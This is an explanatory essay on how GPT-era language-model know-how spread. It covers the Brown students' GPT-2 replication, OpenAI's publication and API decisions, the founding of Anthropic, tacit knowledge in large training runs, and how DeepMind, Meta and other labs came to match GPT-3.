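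On 20 August, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later, two master's students at Brown University released one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted Grover's code, kept most of its settings and used computing time donated by Google, which they valued at about $50,000. The public could download a rough equivalent of the full GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced the model and eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own.

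The students' main difficulty was recreating the training text. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned WebText, and their several attempts to get details of the model and its tests from the GPT-2 researchers failed. They made up their own rules, collecting pages linked from Reddit, keeping only those in English, and removing near-duplicates and documents shorter than 128 tokens. When they later examined the part of WebText that OpenAI had released, they found it included much shorter documents. Their model still predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets, so the exact filters can't have mattered much at that size.

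Their substitute dataset, OpenWebText, became a standard resource. Four years later, people were downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI published an assessment with the full model in November. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. The 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had already released, was almost as convincing as the full one. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of its text at 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model and 6.07 for the next smaller model. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone.

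By November other organisations had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

The lack of misuse is weak evidence about whether the delay was wise. People may have had little use for a model this unreliable, or the delay may have given others time to prepare. OpenAI did keep control of its own copy. By contrast, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how the parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access. But once outsiders know how to build a model, guarding the original only helps while they all hold back, and two students were enough to end the restriction on GPT-2.

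### What the papers gave away

In January 2020 OpenAI published the scaling-law formulas, the fitted constants and the rule for dividing compute all at once. A company with a few million dollars to spend could use the formulas to estimate the loss of a model trained on that budget. OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-2, holding back the full model for nine months even though two students could copy it for $50,000. Of the group's three scaling papers, only the one on transfer to computer code was still unpublished when the group left.

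OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but never released the model's parameters. From June it offered selected customers access through an API, which let their software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive the continuation. Customers could learn what GPT-3 could do but could not copy or examine it, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. In September Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the model itself.

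This is roughly what outsiders had, and lacked, at the end of 2020.

| Subject | Published | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Formulas for loss and the rule for dividing compute | Code and raw results of the experiments |
| GPT-3's design | Number and width of the layers in all eight models | Exact pattern by which some layers ignore distant tokens |
| Training settings | Learning rates, batch sizes and settings of the training algorithm | The trials that led to these choices |
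| Text | Sources, proportions and the rule for keeping web pages | The cleaned text and the contents of two book collections |
| Use of many chips | Type of chip, and the two ways of splitting the model | The software, and how many chips shared each part |
| Mistakes | The bug in the filter for test passages | Most failed or interrupted runs |
| Trained models | All four sizes of GPT-2 | GPT-3 |

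A competent team could have used the published half of this table to specify a model very like GPT-3. The team could have worked out the training compute, chosen the number of layers and copied the learning rate. It would still have had to collect the text and write the software that kept thousands of chips working together.

The unpublished trials mattered more to a team that wanted to change the design slightly. The GPT-3 paper gives a peak learning rate of 0.00006 for the largest model, which a team copying the whole design could use. A team with other chips, a different size of model or another language would not know how far it could raise the rate before training broke down. The OpenAI researchers who had tried other values might know.

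Guessing was also much more expensive at GPT-3's scale. The Brown students could make up their own filters because a failed attempt would have wasted only $50,000 of donated computing. Training GPT-3 once cost about $4.6 million by the outside estimate, about 90 times as much.

Still, the most valuable thing in the GPT-3 paper was probably its result, that a model's skills improved as its loss fell. OpenAI had not known this would happen when it paid for the model. After May 2020, any laboratory considering a rival did know, and could ask for the money with much less risk of an embarrassing failure.

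### Private code and Microsoft's billion

Amodei wanted OpenAI to reveal less than it did, according to *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, an article in The Information (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026). In 2018 he began pushing for OpenAI to review its research before publication for "information hazards", meaning harms that could follow simply from people knowing a result. A paper might alert China to a major advance, for example. He also feared that foreign governments would hack OpenAI. He often wrote memos at home on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies.

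OpenAI's staff were used to sharing their work in company-wide chat channels and a single code repository. Two people told the reporters that Amodei's safety team, and later the team that built GPT-3, kept many of their channels and much of their code private. That made leaks less likely. It may also have left the rest of OpenAI knowing less about how the language models worked, although many members of the GPT-3 team stayed when Amodei left.

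One former OpenAI leader claimed that in 2019 the safety team delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months because it was concerned that GPT-3 could be AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which the article defines as AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. OpenAI had not yet trained GPT-3. The only source for the claim is this unnamed person, who is hardly neutral and also said the safety team "felt like a priesthood." By 2019 Amodei was research director and no longer formally ran the safety team, so it is unclear how far the objection was his. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of the article, has spread the story without adding evidence.

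Kevin Roose, as summarised by 量子位, reports a different quarrel over the same deal. OpenAI had promised in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Amodei wanted the contract to say that Microsoft could not prevent OpenAI from doing this. Amodei says that Altman agreed to deal with it, failed to get it into the contract and let him believe that Altman had raised it with Microsoft. Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

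Both stories could be true, since anyone who thought the next model had even a small chance of being AGI would care a great deal about what the contract allowed. It is harder to believe that the group seriously expected GPT-3 to be AGI, because they trained it and published the methods in May 2020.

### The argument over who could use GPT-3

In 2018, before OpenAI had much to give access to, Amodei proposed that companies and governments that wanted AGI from its commercial arm should have to respect democratic and human-rights norms. According to Weinberg and colleagues, other leaders objected that OpenAI had no expertise in judging this, and the proposal failed.

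The issue came up again when OpenAI prepared the API. Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman which customers could test GPT-3. He saw a list that had gone through internal approval, then discovered a longer one, according to 量子位. He suspected that the leadership had bypassed the review to sell the product sooner. The summary tells this story before mentioning Microsoft's investment, but that deal dates from 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so the argument probably took place in 2020.

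That year Altman also wanted to give the musician Kanye West early access. Clark objected because West had just posted a video of himself urinating on a Grammy award, and the invitation did not go out.

These were disagreements about customers and the release of a product. They had little to do with whether other laboratories could build a similar model, because nobody can learn how to train GPT-3 by sending it questions. More testers might have led to more misuse, or just to more publicity.

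### Why did people who feared a race publish at all?

Critics of Anthropic ask why researchers who worried about AI moving too fast told competitors how to build bigger models. Part of the answer is that misuse and acceleration call for different precautions. Keeping a trained model private stops a spammer who couldn't train one, but it does less to stop a rival laboratory, which mainly needs the method. Someone worried only about misuse could reasonably have published the GPT-3 paper and withheld the model. This defence fits the reasons OpenAI gave in 2019, but it is weaker for Amodei if he really was warning colleagues in 2018 that a paper could tip off a rival state.

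Scientific custom explains the group's decision to publish better than it justifies it. Shevlane observes in *Artefacts of Intelligence* that openly sharing software is routine and expected in AI research. So is publishing papers. Researchers build careers on them, and Jared Kaplan was still a university professor. Other scientists also have more reason to believe a result if the paper gives enough detail to check it. But OpenAI had broken with custom over GPT-2 and survived the complaints, so it could have withheld work again.

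The Charter doesn't settle the matter either. In it, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. OpenAI quoted that expectation when it withheld GPT-2, and anyone at the company who wanted to hold back the scaling laws could have quoted it too.

A stronger argument for publishing is that the results served as a warning, as OpenAI had already said of its earlier measurements. Few governments would have taken a company's word that AI was about to improve quickly, and a line that stayed straight while compute grew by many orders of magnitude was much harder to dismiss. That is a good reason to publish the curves but a poor one to publish the rule for dividing compute or GPT-3's learning rates, which are very useful to someone building a model and almost no use to a government.

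OpenAI had also argued that others could reproduce its work anyway. The copies of GPT-2 support this claim, but only for a cheap model that OpenAI had already described. They are not evidence that another laboratory would have measured the scaling laws that year, or paid to train a model the size of GPT-3 without being told that it worked.

The group probably published because publishing was the default and good for everyone's career, and because it feared misuse and a world caught unprepared more than it feared helping competitors. Amodei also did not decide alone. Most of his co-authors on the GPT-3 paper did not follow him to Anthropic and may not have shared his worries about secrecy. Internal emails could show whether anyone proposed holding back the scaling laws, but none on that subject seem to have become public.

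## What expertise left OpenAI with the founders, and what stayed?

About thirteen people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in the winter of 2020–21. They took their experience planning and running very large training runs, and apparently some research documents. OpenAI kept its code, its data, its supercomputer, the engineers who ran it, and Alec Radford. Within two years it had trained GPT-4 and forecast the model's loss from much smaller runs, so it had kept the ability to scale.

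### The terms of the "divorce"

Dario Amodei considered quitting in 2017 over the idea of selling AGI to governments, according to the Wall Street Journal account in To Vima. In 2019 he considered a job at DeepMind. Jared Kaplan suggested that they start a company instead, according to 龙's summary of Kevin Roose's article in The Atlantic. If Amodei had taken the job, some of OpenAI's know-how would have reached a much richer rival without Anthropic existing.

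In 2020 the seven founders opened a secret chat channel called BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They used it to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many GPUs they needed, according to 量子位. Dario Amodei offered to stay if his safety team could block product launches. OpenAI refused, and the two sides began negotiating what they called the divorce. Daniela Amodei led the talks for the group, according to To Vima.

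They reportedly agreed on four things:

- For a few weeks, the group could recruit OpenAI's staff.
- For a year after that, it could not approach them.
- It could take some internal research documents.
- Neither side would disparage the other in public.

The two Chinese summaries of Roose's article agree about recruiting but differ about documents. 龙 writes that the group won permission to take them, while 量子位 lists them among the points under negotiation. Neither summary mentions permission to take code, training data or GPT-3's parameters.

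California law helps explain this bargain. With a few exceptions, such as the sale of a business, the state voids any contract that stops people from working for a competitor or starting one. Its supreme court confirmed in 2008 that even narrow restrictions of this kind are void. OpenAI therefore could not stop the group from building language models elsewhere, though trade-secret law did let it stop them from taking confidential documents and code. The group needed OpenAI's permission for the documents, and OpenAI wanted a promise that the recruiting would end.

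In some other places, employers can restrict such moves. Fortune (2025) reported that London-based Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to 12 months, during which they drew a salary but did no work. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that such clauses reduce movement. After Michigan's legislators repealed a ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, inventors there became about 8% less likely to change employers, compared with inventors in states that still refused to enforce the clauses.

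OpenAI may also have underestimated the competition. OpenAI wrote in its farewell notice that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", and Sam Altman looked forward to collaborating with it. If OpenAI expected a research partner, it would have had less reason to object to a few documents.

OpenAI was much stricter about everything else. Amodei announced the departures at an online staff meeting in December. Before the meeting ended, OpenAI had cut off the seven founders' email and chat accounts and remotely locked their laptops. A few hours later, they held their first meeting as a new company, with no GPUs or data.

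### How many people left?

Published counts of those who left range from seven to about sixteen, partly because they refer to different moments. Seven people resigned at the December meeting. OpenAI's notice mentions Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues. The Journal reports that the two Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees" left, or about thirteen people. Tech Brew (2026) gives the highest count, with the two Amodeis and roughly 14 senior researchers leaving.

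A better check is the list of names that Howie Lempel compiled from public information such as LinkedIn profiles and posted in an online discussion of OpenAI's safety work. It has 13 people who went to Anthropic: the seven founders, Benjamin Mann, Tom Henighan, Amanda Askell, Danny Hernandez, Nicholas Joseph and Kamal Ndousse. Lempel warned that the list was not comprehensive, but its total matches the Journal's number. The list also suggests that "senior researchers" is the wrong description for the whole group, since Jack Clark, Askell and Hernandez came from the policy team and Kaplan was only a consultant to OpenAI.

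The departures took several months. Commenters on a forum thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* pieced together some of the dates from LinkedIn, where Joseph's profile gave January 2021 and Askell's gave February, which fits a recruiting period that continued after the announcement. The thread also names people who left at about the same time for other reasons. Jacob Jackson went to work on his own project, and Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's main alignment team, didn't join Anthropic either, so counting every departure that winter would overstate how many people left for Anthropic.

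Eight of Lempel's 13 co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and Hernandez had led one of the scaling studies. So about nine of them had published work on large language models or scaling at OpenAI, and perhaps half of those had run very large models themselves.

### Papers, files, know-how and belief

What these people knew could reach another company in several forms, and only some of it depended on their moving.

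| What can move | How it moves | What the group had | What OpenAI still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Anyone can read them | All of them | All of them |
| Documents and code | Someone copies the files | Some documents, by one account | All the files |
| Tacit knowledge | People move, or work side by side | What 13 people had learned | What everyone else had learned |
| Conviction about what will work | People see results, or trust someone who has | A strong belief in scale | The same belief, held by Sutskever and others |

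In most rows, OpenAI kept what the group took with it. Copying a document leaves the original in place, and a company loses tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice, only if nobody who remains has it. The risk of such a loss was greater than usual here because Amodei's teams had worked partly in private, as Z Finance also recounts. But the code was on OpenAI's systems, and most of the GPT-3 team could read it.

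In *Is OpenAI OK?*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has followed scaling research for years, treats conviction as OpenAI's main advantage in 2020, though it is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like expertise. He argues that OpenAI had far fewer resources than Google or DeepMind but had "taste", and bet heavily on scaling just as it began to work. His counterexample is Baidu, whose researchers published the first modern paper on scaling laws. OpenAI was the company that acted on the measurements, and Gwern asks where the Baidu researchers are now.

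The seven founders took this conviction with them, but Gwern's list of the people who had it also includes Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who stayed. GPT-3's success had also made the conviction more common, and Gwern thinks that following a proven approach takes money more than genius. If he is right, the founders' belief in scale would have helped a competitor most before GPT-3 was published in May 2020, when they were still at OpenAI.

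### Why written instructions may not be enough

The best-known study of tacit knowledge is about the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It produces powerful pulses of infrared light from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. The laser was fairly cheap and simple, and several British laboratories decided to build their own.

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists who were trying to build lasers. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported finding nobody who had built a working laser from published sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with somebody who already had one working, through visits, telephone calls or a change of job. Advice from an intermediary who had never built one wasn't enough. Some scientists also held back information from rivals by answering their questions truthfully but volunteering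 nothing more.

Often the builders did not know which details mattered, and this was a bigger difficulty than secrecy. The wires between the capacitors and the electrodes had to be short, for example, but a circuit diagram doesn't give the length of a wire. A newcomer might reasonably put the heavy capacitors wherever there was room, and then the laser would not work. Someone who had seen a working laser would copy its odd layout, perhaps without knowing why it mattered.

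Unlike a laser, software can be copied exactly. Its code has to specify every step, so it has no equivalent of an unmarked wire. The two Brown University students who copied GPT-2 started from another group's published code and had no help from the researchers who built the original. Their success is the opposite of what Collins found, at least for a model that cost about $50,000 to train.

GPT-3 is more like the laser. OpenAI had published a description but no training code, so another laboratory had to write its own. A cluster of thousands of GPUs is also a physical machine, in which chips fail and connections slow down. The loss can also jump suddenly during training. An engineer has to decide whether to wait, return to an earlier saved copy of the model or lower the learning rate, while the cluster costs thousands of dollars an hour. Engineers who have been through this before will probably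 decide better, and it is difficult to write down everything they base their decisions on.

The learning-rate warm-up used in OpenAI's scaling research distorted its results for small models. Kaplan and his co-authors hadn't noticed the problem, so a competitor could not have learned about it by talking to them. The people who left therefore took a mistaken rule about model size with them, along with their skills.

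Companies behave as if their staff know things that the papers don't contain. Fortune reported that by 2025 OpenAI was offering retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional equity of $20 million or more to stop people from joining Sutskever's new company. This is only indirect evidence of tacit knowledge, since an employer also pays for a good researcher's future ideas.

### What happens when researchers change jobs?

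Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat tried to measure how much knowledge moves with a person in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (2012). They followed 9,483 elite life scientists in the United States and looked at the papers and patents each had produced before moving to a new institution. If knowledge moves with people, citations to that earlier work should rise near the new institution and might fall near the old one.

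After a scientist moved, citations to their papers rose markedly at the destination. Other scientists at the old location kept citing the papers almost as often as before, but citations to the scientist's patents fell there. This suggests that industrial uses of knowledge depend more on personal contact than academic uses do.

This pattern seems plausible for OpenAI too. The new employer gains a good deal, and the old one keeps using what it has already learned, with some loss in practical applications. But the study covers individual scientists, mostly at universities, and citations only track written knowledge. A group that moves together, as Anthropic's founders did, also keeps its division of labour and its habits of working together.

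*Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), by Song, Almeida and Wu, is more directly about one company learning from another. The researchers used patents to trace engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones, then checked whether the new employer began building on the old employer's inventions. The new employer was more likely to do so if it was not already committed to its own line of research, if the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and if the engineer worked outside its main business.

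Anthropic had no earlier line of research to defend, so it could adopt a new arrival's methods straight away. At a big established laboratory, the same people might have had to argue for those methods for years. This may make the founders' knowledge look easier to transfer than it was, since using it themselves at Anthropic doesn't show how well they could have taught it to an existing organisation.

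### The people and machines that stayed

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, is the best record of who stayed. Its list of contributors includes Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who built GPT-2; Nick Ryder, the only one of GPT-3's four equal first authors who stayed; Scott Gray, who wrote the fast GPU code; and Sutskever. The list also includes all six people who made the clusters run efficiently for GPT-3.

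Several of them had senior jobs on GPT-4. Christopher Berner led the supercomputing work, Chris Hesse shared responsibility for making the infrastructure usable, and Ryder led the work on architecture and data. Jakub Pachocki and Greg Brockman came from the Dota 2 project. Pachocki led GPT-4's pretraining as a whole, and Brockman led the infrastructure.

OpenAI lost Tom Brown and Mann, but it could now make full use of Brockman, an engineer who already worked there. The Amodeis had kept him off the language project, and after they left he became one of the main engineers on its next model. Mira Murati, who had also been at the company throughout and had led the launch of the API, took over research, product and partnerships in December 2020.

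OpenAI also kept most of its experience with human feedback. Lempel counted seven people on its main alignment team at the time of the split, who had together written a paper on training models to summarise text. None had gone to Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI when he wrote. Christiano had left, but Jan Leike soon arrived to lead the team. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao writes that quickly growing interest in catastrophic risks attracted new recruits who "restocked OpenAI's Safety clan" and also added to Anthropic's staff.

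The result was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They trained GPT-3 on human preferences, partly using requests that customers had sent through the API. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic had people who knew the method, but it had no product in 2021, so it lacked a comparable supply of customer requests.

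Most of the senior researchers who stayed at OpenAI have since left, but only after several years. Sutskever left in May 2024, when Pachocki succeeded him as chief scientist (Fortune, 2024), and Radford left at the end of that year. Both were at OpenAI throughout GPT-4's development.

### Could OpenAI still predict a large training run?

If the departures had cost OpenAI its skill in scaling, GPT-4 should have been where the loss became obvious. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the research on scaling laws and predicted the gains from GPT-3, and both had gone. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss without them, using the formula

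$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

This formula has the same form as the one that Henighan, Kaplan and their co-authors had fitted in 2020, before the split. Both are a power law in training compute, *C*, with a negative exponent, *b*, plus a constant, *c*, for the unavoidable loss.

The OpenAI team trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. They fitted *a*, *b* and *c* to the results and extended the curve. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any of its early results. To reduce the chance that the model had already seen the test text, they measured the loss on OpenAI's own private code. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

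This was a harder test than the GPT-3 team had faced, because that team had extended its power law by a factor of only 100, and an error in the exponent matters more over a larger range. If the true exponent is −0.050 but the fit gives −0.055, the predicted reducible loss will be about 2% too low after a hundredfold increase in compute and about 4.5% too low after a ten-thousandfold increase. The second error could be as large as the gain from a major change in design. A forecast over that range requires an accurate curve and a large run with no problems, such as a badly chosen learning rate, that would make its loss deviate from the curve.

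The team also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Nobody had a formula for predicting a specific skill when OpenAI paid for GPT-3. The researchers fitted a power law to the average logarithm of a model's success rate on each problem, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extended it to GPT-4. The published example, which covered 23 problems, was accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems, and the researchers wrote that some abilities remained hard to forecast.

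Outsiders can't check the fit, because OpenAI published a graph without the underlying data or the amount of compute. It also chose which predictions to show. But it seems very likely that OpenAI's forecasting skill was real, because the company had to decide how to spend its largest training budget so far, and a good forecast would help with that even if no one else saw it. The method owed a great deal to Kaplan and McCandlish, but by 2022 OpenAI could use it without them.

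### Did the departures slow OpenAI down?

When Amodei announced that he was leaving, people at the staff meeting wondered who would train GPT-4, according to 龙. OpenAI's next big model did take longer. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2. OpenAI then took 27 months to finish training GPT-4, if Gwern's date of about August 2022 is right, and another seven to release it.

The timing fits a loss of expertise, but it also fits a much harder project. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said it had spent two years rebuilding all of its training software and designing a new supercomputer with Microsoft, with GPT-3.5 as a trial run. The rebuilding must have begun within a few months of the split. OpenAI may have needed new software because two of the main developers of the old version had left, but more probably the old software did not suit a much larger model and a new machine, and the company would have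 replaced much of it anyway.

OpenAI kept making progress after the founders left. In July 2021 it published *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues, which introduced Codex, a model with 12 billion parameters. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. Kaplan, Amodei, McCandlish and Joseph are co-authors, all listed as being at Anthropic by then, so the project had started before they left. OpenAI's staff finished it and turned it into a product within about eight months of the split.

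Hao's account explains why this continuity annoyed some of those who cared most about safety. She writes that scaling laws, code generation and RLHF all began as safety projects and later brought OpenAI commercial success. Many of the people involved felt that Altman had co-opted their work. Their grievance implies that OpenAI could keep using what they had made.

Gwern worries that after losing its best judges of ideas, a company can keep enlarging a method that works and look healthy for years, then miss the next important method. He first wondered about this in 2021, when he heard about the departures to Anthropic, and returned to it after Sutskever left in 2024. His opinion is very hard to test, because a declining company and a healthy one would look the same for a long time. More than five years after the split, 龙 still described OpenAI and Anthropic as evenly matched. OpenAI might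 have been further ahead if the group had stayed, but there is no good evidence that losing them set back GPT-4 by more than a few months, if at all.

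## How did other laboratories come to match GPT-3?

DeepMind trained a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, and by August 2022 about ten other companies and partnerships had trained models of similar size. They learned from OpenAI's papers what to build, and several used free software from Nvidia to build it. Some also employed former OpenAI staff, but apparently none employed anyone who had worked at Anthropic.

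### The models in order

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The table lists the best-known models that approached or exceeded that size by the end of 2022. Several of the training dates are estimates from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022). The compute figures are rounded and given in units of 10²³ operations. The last column names people on each project who had worked at OpenAI.

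| Model | Developer | Parameters, billions | Compute | Trained | Announced | From OpenAI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peking University and partners | 207 | 0.5 | Late 2020 or early 2021 | April 2021 | None known |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 6 | November and December 2020 | December 2021 | Geoffrey Irving |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | About 5 | Between October 2020 and May 2021 | May 2021 | None known |
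| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 | 178 | 3 | About June 2021 | August 2021 | None known |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 9 | About July 2021 | October 2021 | Rewon Child |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | 25 | About November 2021 | April 2022 | Rewon Child, David Luan |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | 3 to 4 | November 2021 to January 2022 | May 2022 | Susan Zhang |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 | 4 | March to July 2022 | July 2022 | None known |
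| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | 130 | 3 | May to July 2022 | August 2022 | None known |

Parameter counts don't reliably show who had caught up with GPT-3. PanGu-α was larger, but its developers trained the biggest version on about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion, and Cottier is 90% confident that it was clearly worse. Announcement dates can also mislead, since DeepMind waited a year to announce Gopher. Two more Chinese companies followed in late 2021, Inspur with Yuan 1.0 (245 billion parameters) and Baidu with ERNIE 3.0 Titan (260 billion).

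The names in the last column come from author lists and public accounts of people's careers, so "none known" is weak evidence. Child, who had worked on the early method of splitting GPT-3 across chips, is an author of both the Megatron-Turing and PaLM papers. Luan, another PaLM author, had helped write the GPT-2 paper. Microsoft had also built OpenAI's supercomputer and held a licence to GPT-3. Google and Microsoft could therefore draw on experience from OpenAI without hiring anyone from the group that founded Anthropic.

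### How GPT-3 caught other researchers' attention

OpenAI announced GPT-3 quietly. A senior employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back for months, and the team wrote it to avoid hype. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), part of the same study, used Google search data to see when people noticed. For six weeks after the paper appeared on 28 May 2020, searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of their later peak. They rose sharply after 11 July, when people with early access to the API began posting demonstrations on Twitter, and peaked in the week of 19 July. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working software.

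Watching GPT-3 write code made people want a model like it. OpenAI's decision to sell access through an API therefore probably did more to attract competitors than the API's lack of technical detail would suggest.

Karen Hao describes the reaction inside other companies in her book *Empire of AI*. Google's researchers were shocked that OpenAI had got ahead of them with the transformer, a Google invention. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to combine its scattered computing power and train one giant model, but executives didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. At Meta, then called Facebook, researchers asked for the resources to build large language models, but their executives weren't interested, so they had to find computing time themselves.

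Hao's account doesn't fully fit Google, which trained PaLM, with three times GPT-3's parameters and eight times its compute, about a year before ChatGPT. Google's executives were probably reluctant to merge rival teams, since they allowed one of those teams to build a very large model. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google had the resources to build something like GPT-3 even before OpenAI did, but she didn't know whether it would have been a priority.

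### DeepMind trained Gopher before the founders left

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) reports that DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020. That is just over 38 days, so training must have begun by about 23 November to finish by the end of the year. This was before Dario Amodei told OpenAI's staff in December that he was leaving. Anthropic did not yet exist, so its founding can't have helped DeepMind build Gopher.

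Gopher was also better than GPT-3. DeepMind could compare it with earlier language models on 124 tasks, and Gopher beat the best of them on 100.

Much of the design came from OpenAI's papers. Rae and colleagues started from GPT-2's architecture and changed two components. As OpenAI had done with GPT-3, they trained on 300 billion tokens and let the model read 2,048 at a time. They also cite the OpenAI scaling laws and describe GPT-3 as the model that achieved the predicted gains.

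DeepMind had to do the engineering itself, because it used Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and different software. Gopher's parameters and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps took up 2.5 tebibytes. Each TPU core had 16 gibibytes of memory, so storing all this required at least 160 cores. To save memory, the team discarded many intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which used 17% of the chips' time. The team also limited gradients to a length of 0.25, a quarter of GPT-3's limit, because this made training more stable.

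Their method of storing parameters as 16-bit numbers performed slightly worse than one that keeps more precise copies. They rounded each parameter up or down at random, with the odds set so that the errors would average out. A value a quarter of the way from one storable number to the next would round up a quarter of the time. They discovered the difference in performance later, by training models, and couldn't have learned of it from OpenAI's papers.

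DeepMind had some help from Irving, last author on the Gopher paper, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, three months before the scaling-law paper came out. At OpenAI he had worked with Amodei and Tom Brown on training GPT-2 to follow human preferences. Hao reports that soon after Irving arrived, he circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI that argued for scaling up language models. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had already started scaling up its models when GPT-3 appeared, because he and others wanted them for safety research, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

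So Irving brought OpenAI's conviction about scale to DeepMind more than a year before the founders left, and before anyone outside OpenAI could read the scaling laws. It is harder to say how much this mattered. The Gopher paper credits him with helping to design the model and working on 16-bit training, but it also credits dozens of other people, who did most of the engineering. At least one Gopher contributor had moved the other way, to OpenAI, by the time the paper appeared.

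### What Meta still had to work out

Meta set out to copy GPT-3, so its OPT-175B is a good test of how much a competent team could do with the published details. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write in *OPT* that they largely followed GPT-3's settings, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. Their model has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-3, but they used a peak learning rate twice as high and batches of 2 million tokens instead of 3.2 million.

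Meta published a logbook of the run, and the OPT paper summarises the main problems. The first was hardware failure. Over two months of training on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs, the team had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. It estimates that training restarted automatically at least 70 more times, which makes well over one interruption a day. For each manual restart, engineers ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

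The other big problem was that the loss sometimes shot upwards and did not come back down. Meta used loss scaling, a standard technique that multiplies the loss to keep gradients from becoming too small to store. Software adjusted the multiplier, reducing it whenever a gradient became too large. Before the loss diverged, the multiplier tended to collapse towards zero, while the numbers in the network's last layer grew sharply. The engineers used these two signs to choose a saved copy of the model from before the trouble, checking that the multiplier was still at least 1. They then lowered the learning rate and resumed training from that copy.

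Zhang and colleagues also tried several other remedies during the run:

- They tightened the limit on gradient length from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training, which helped.
- They replaced the Adam-type training algorithm with a simpler one. Improvement soon stalled, and they changed back.
- They reset the loss multiplier, which rescued some of the failed runs.
- They installed a newer version of Nvidia's software, which calmed the last layer and made training faster.

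They had also dropped parts of a public text collection beforehand because these made gradients spike in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

All this took a lot of time. The technical note *OPT-175B* dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 days. At the speed Meta measured, the computation alone would have taken about 33 days. By the note's calculation, the cluster was doing useful work 52% to 59% of the time. The higher figure is based on Susan Zhang's statement that training lasted 56 days.

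Experience should help most with problems like these. But Zhang, the paper's first author, had already worked at OpenAI on the large system that learned to play Dota 2. Her background may be the reason Meta's team got through the run at all, or the run may show that even experienced people had to work these problems out afresh on a new cluster, and we can't tell which from one project.

Two years after GPT-3, Meta had matched its size but probably not its quality. With no examples in the prompt, OPT-175B did about as well as GPT-3 on average, but it fell behind when both models were given examples, and GPT-3 was best known for its ability to learn from them. Cottier first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication because its accuracy was within about two percentage points of GPT-3's on 14 tests. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly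 less capable than GPT-3 overall. OPT-175B may have been worse partly because Meta had collected only 180 billion tokens of text for a training run planned around 300 billion, so it had to train the model on much of the text more than once.

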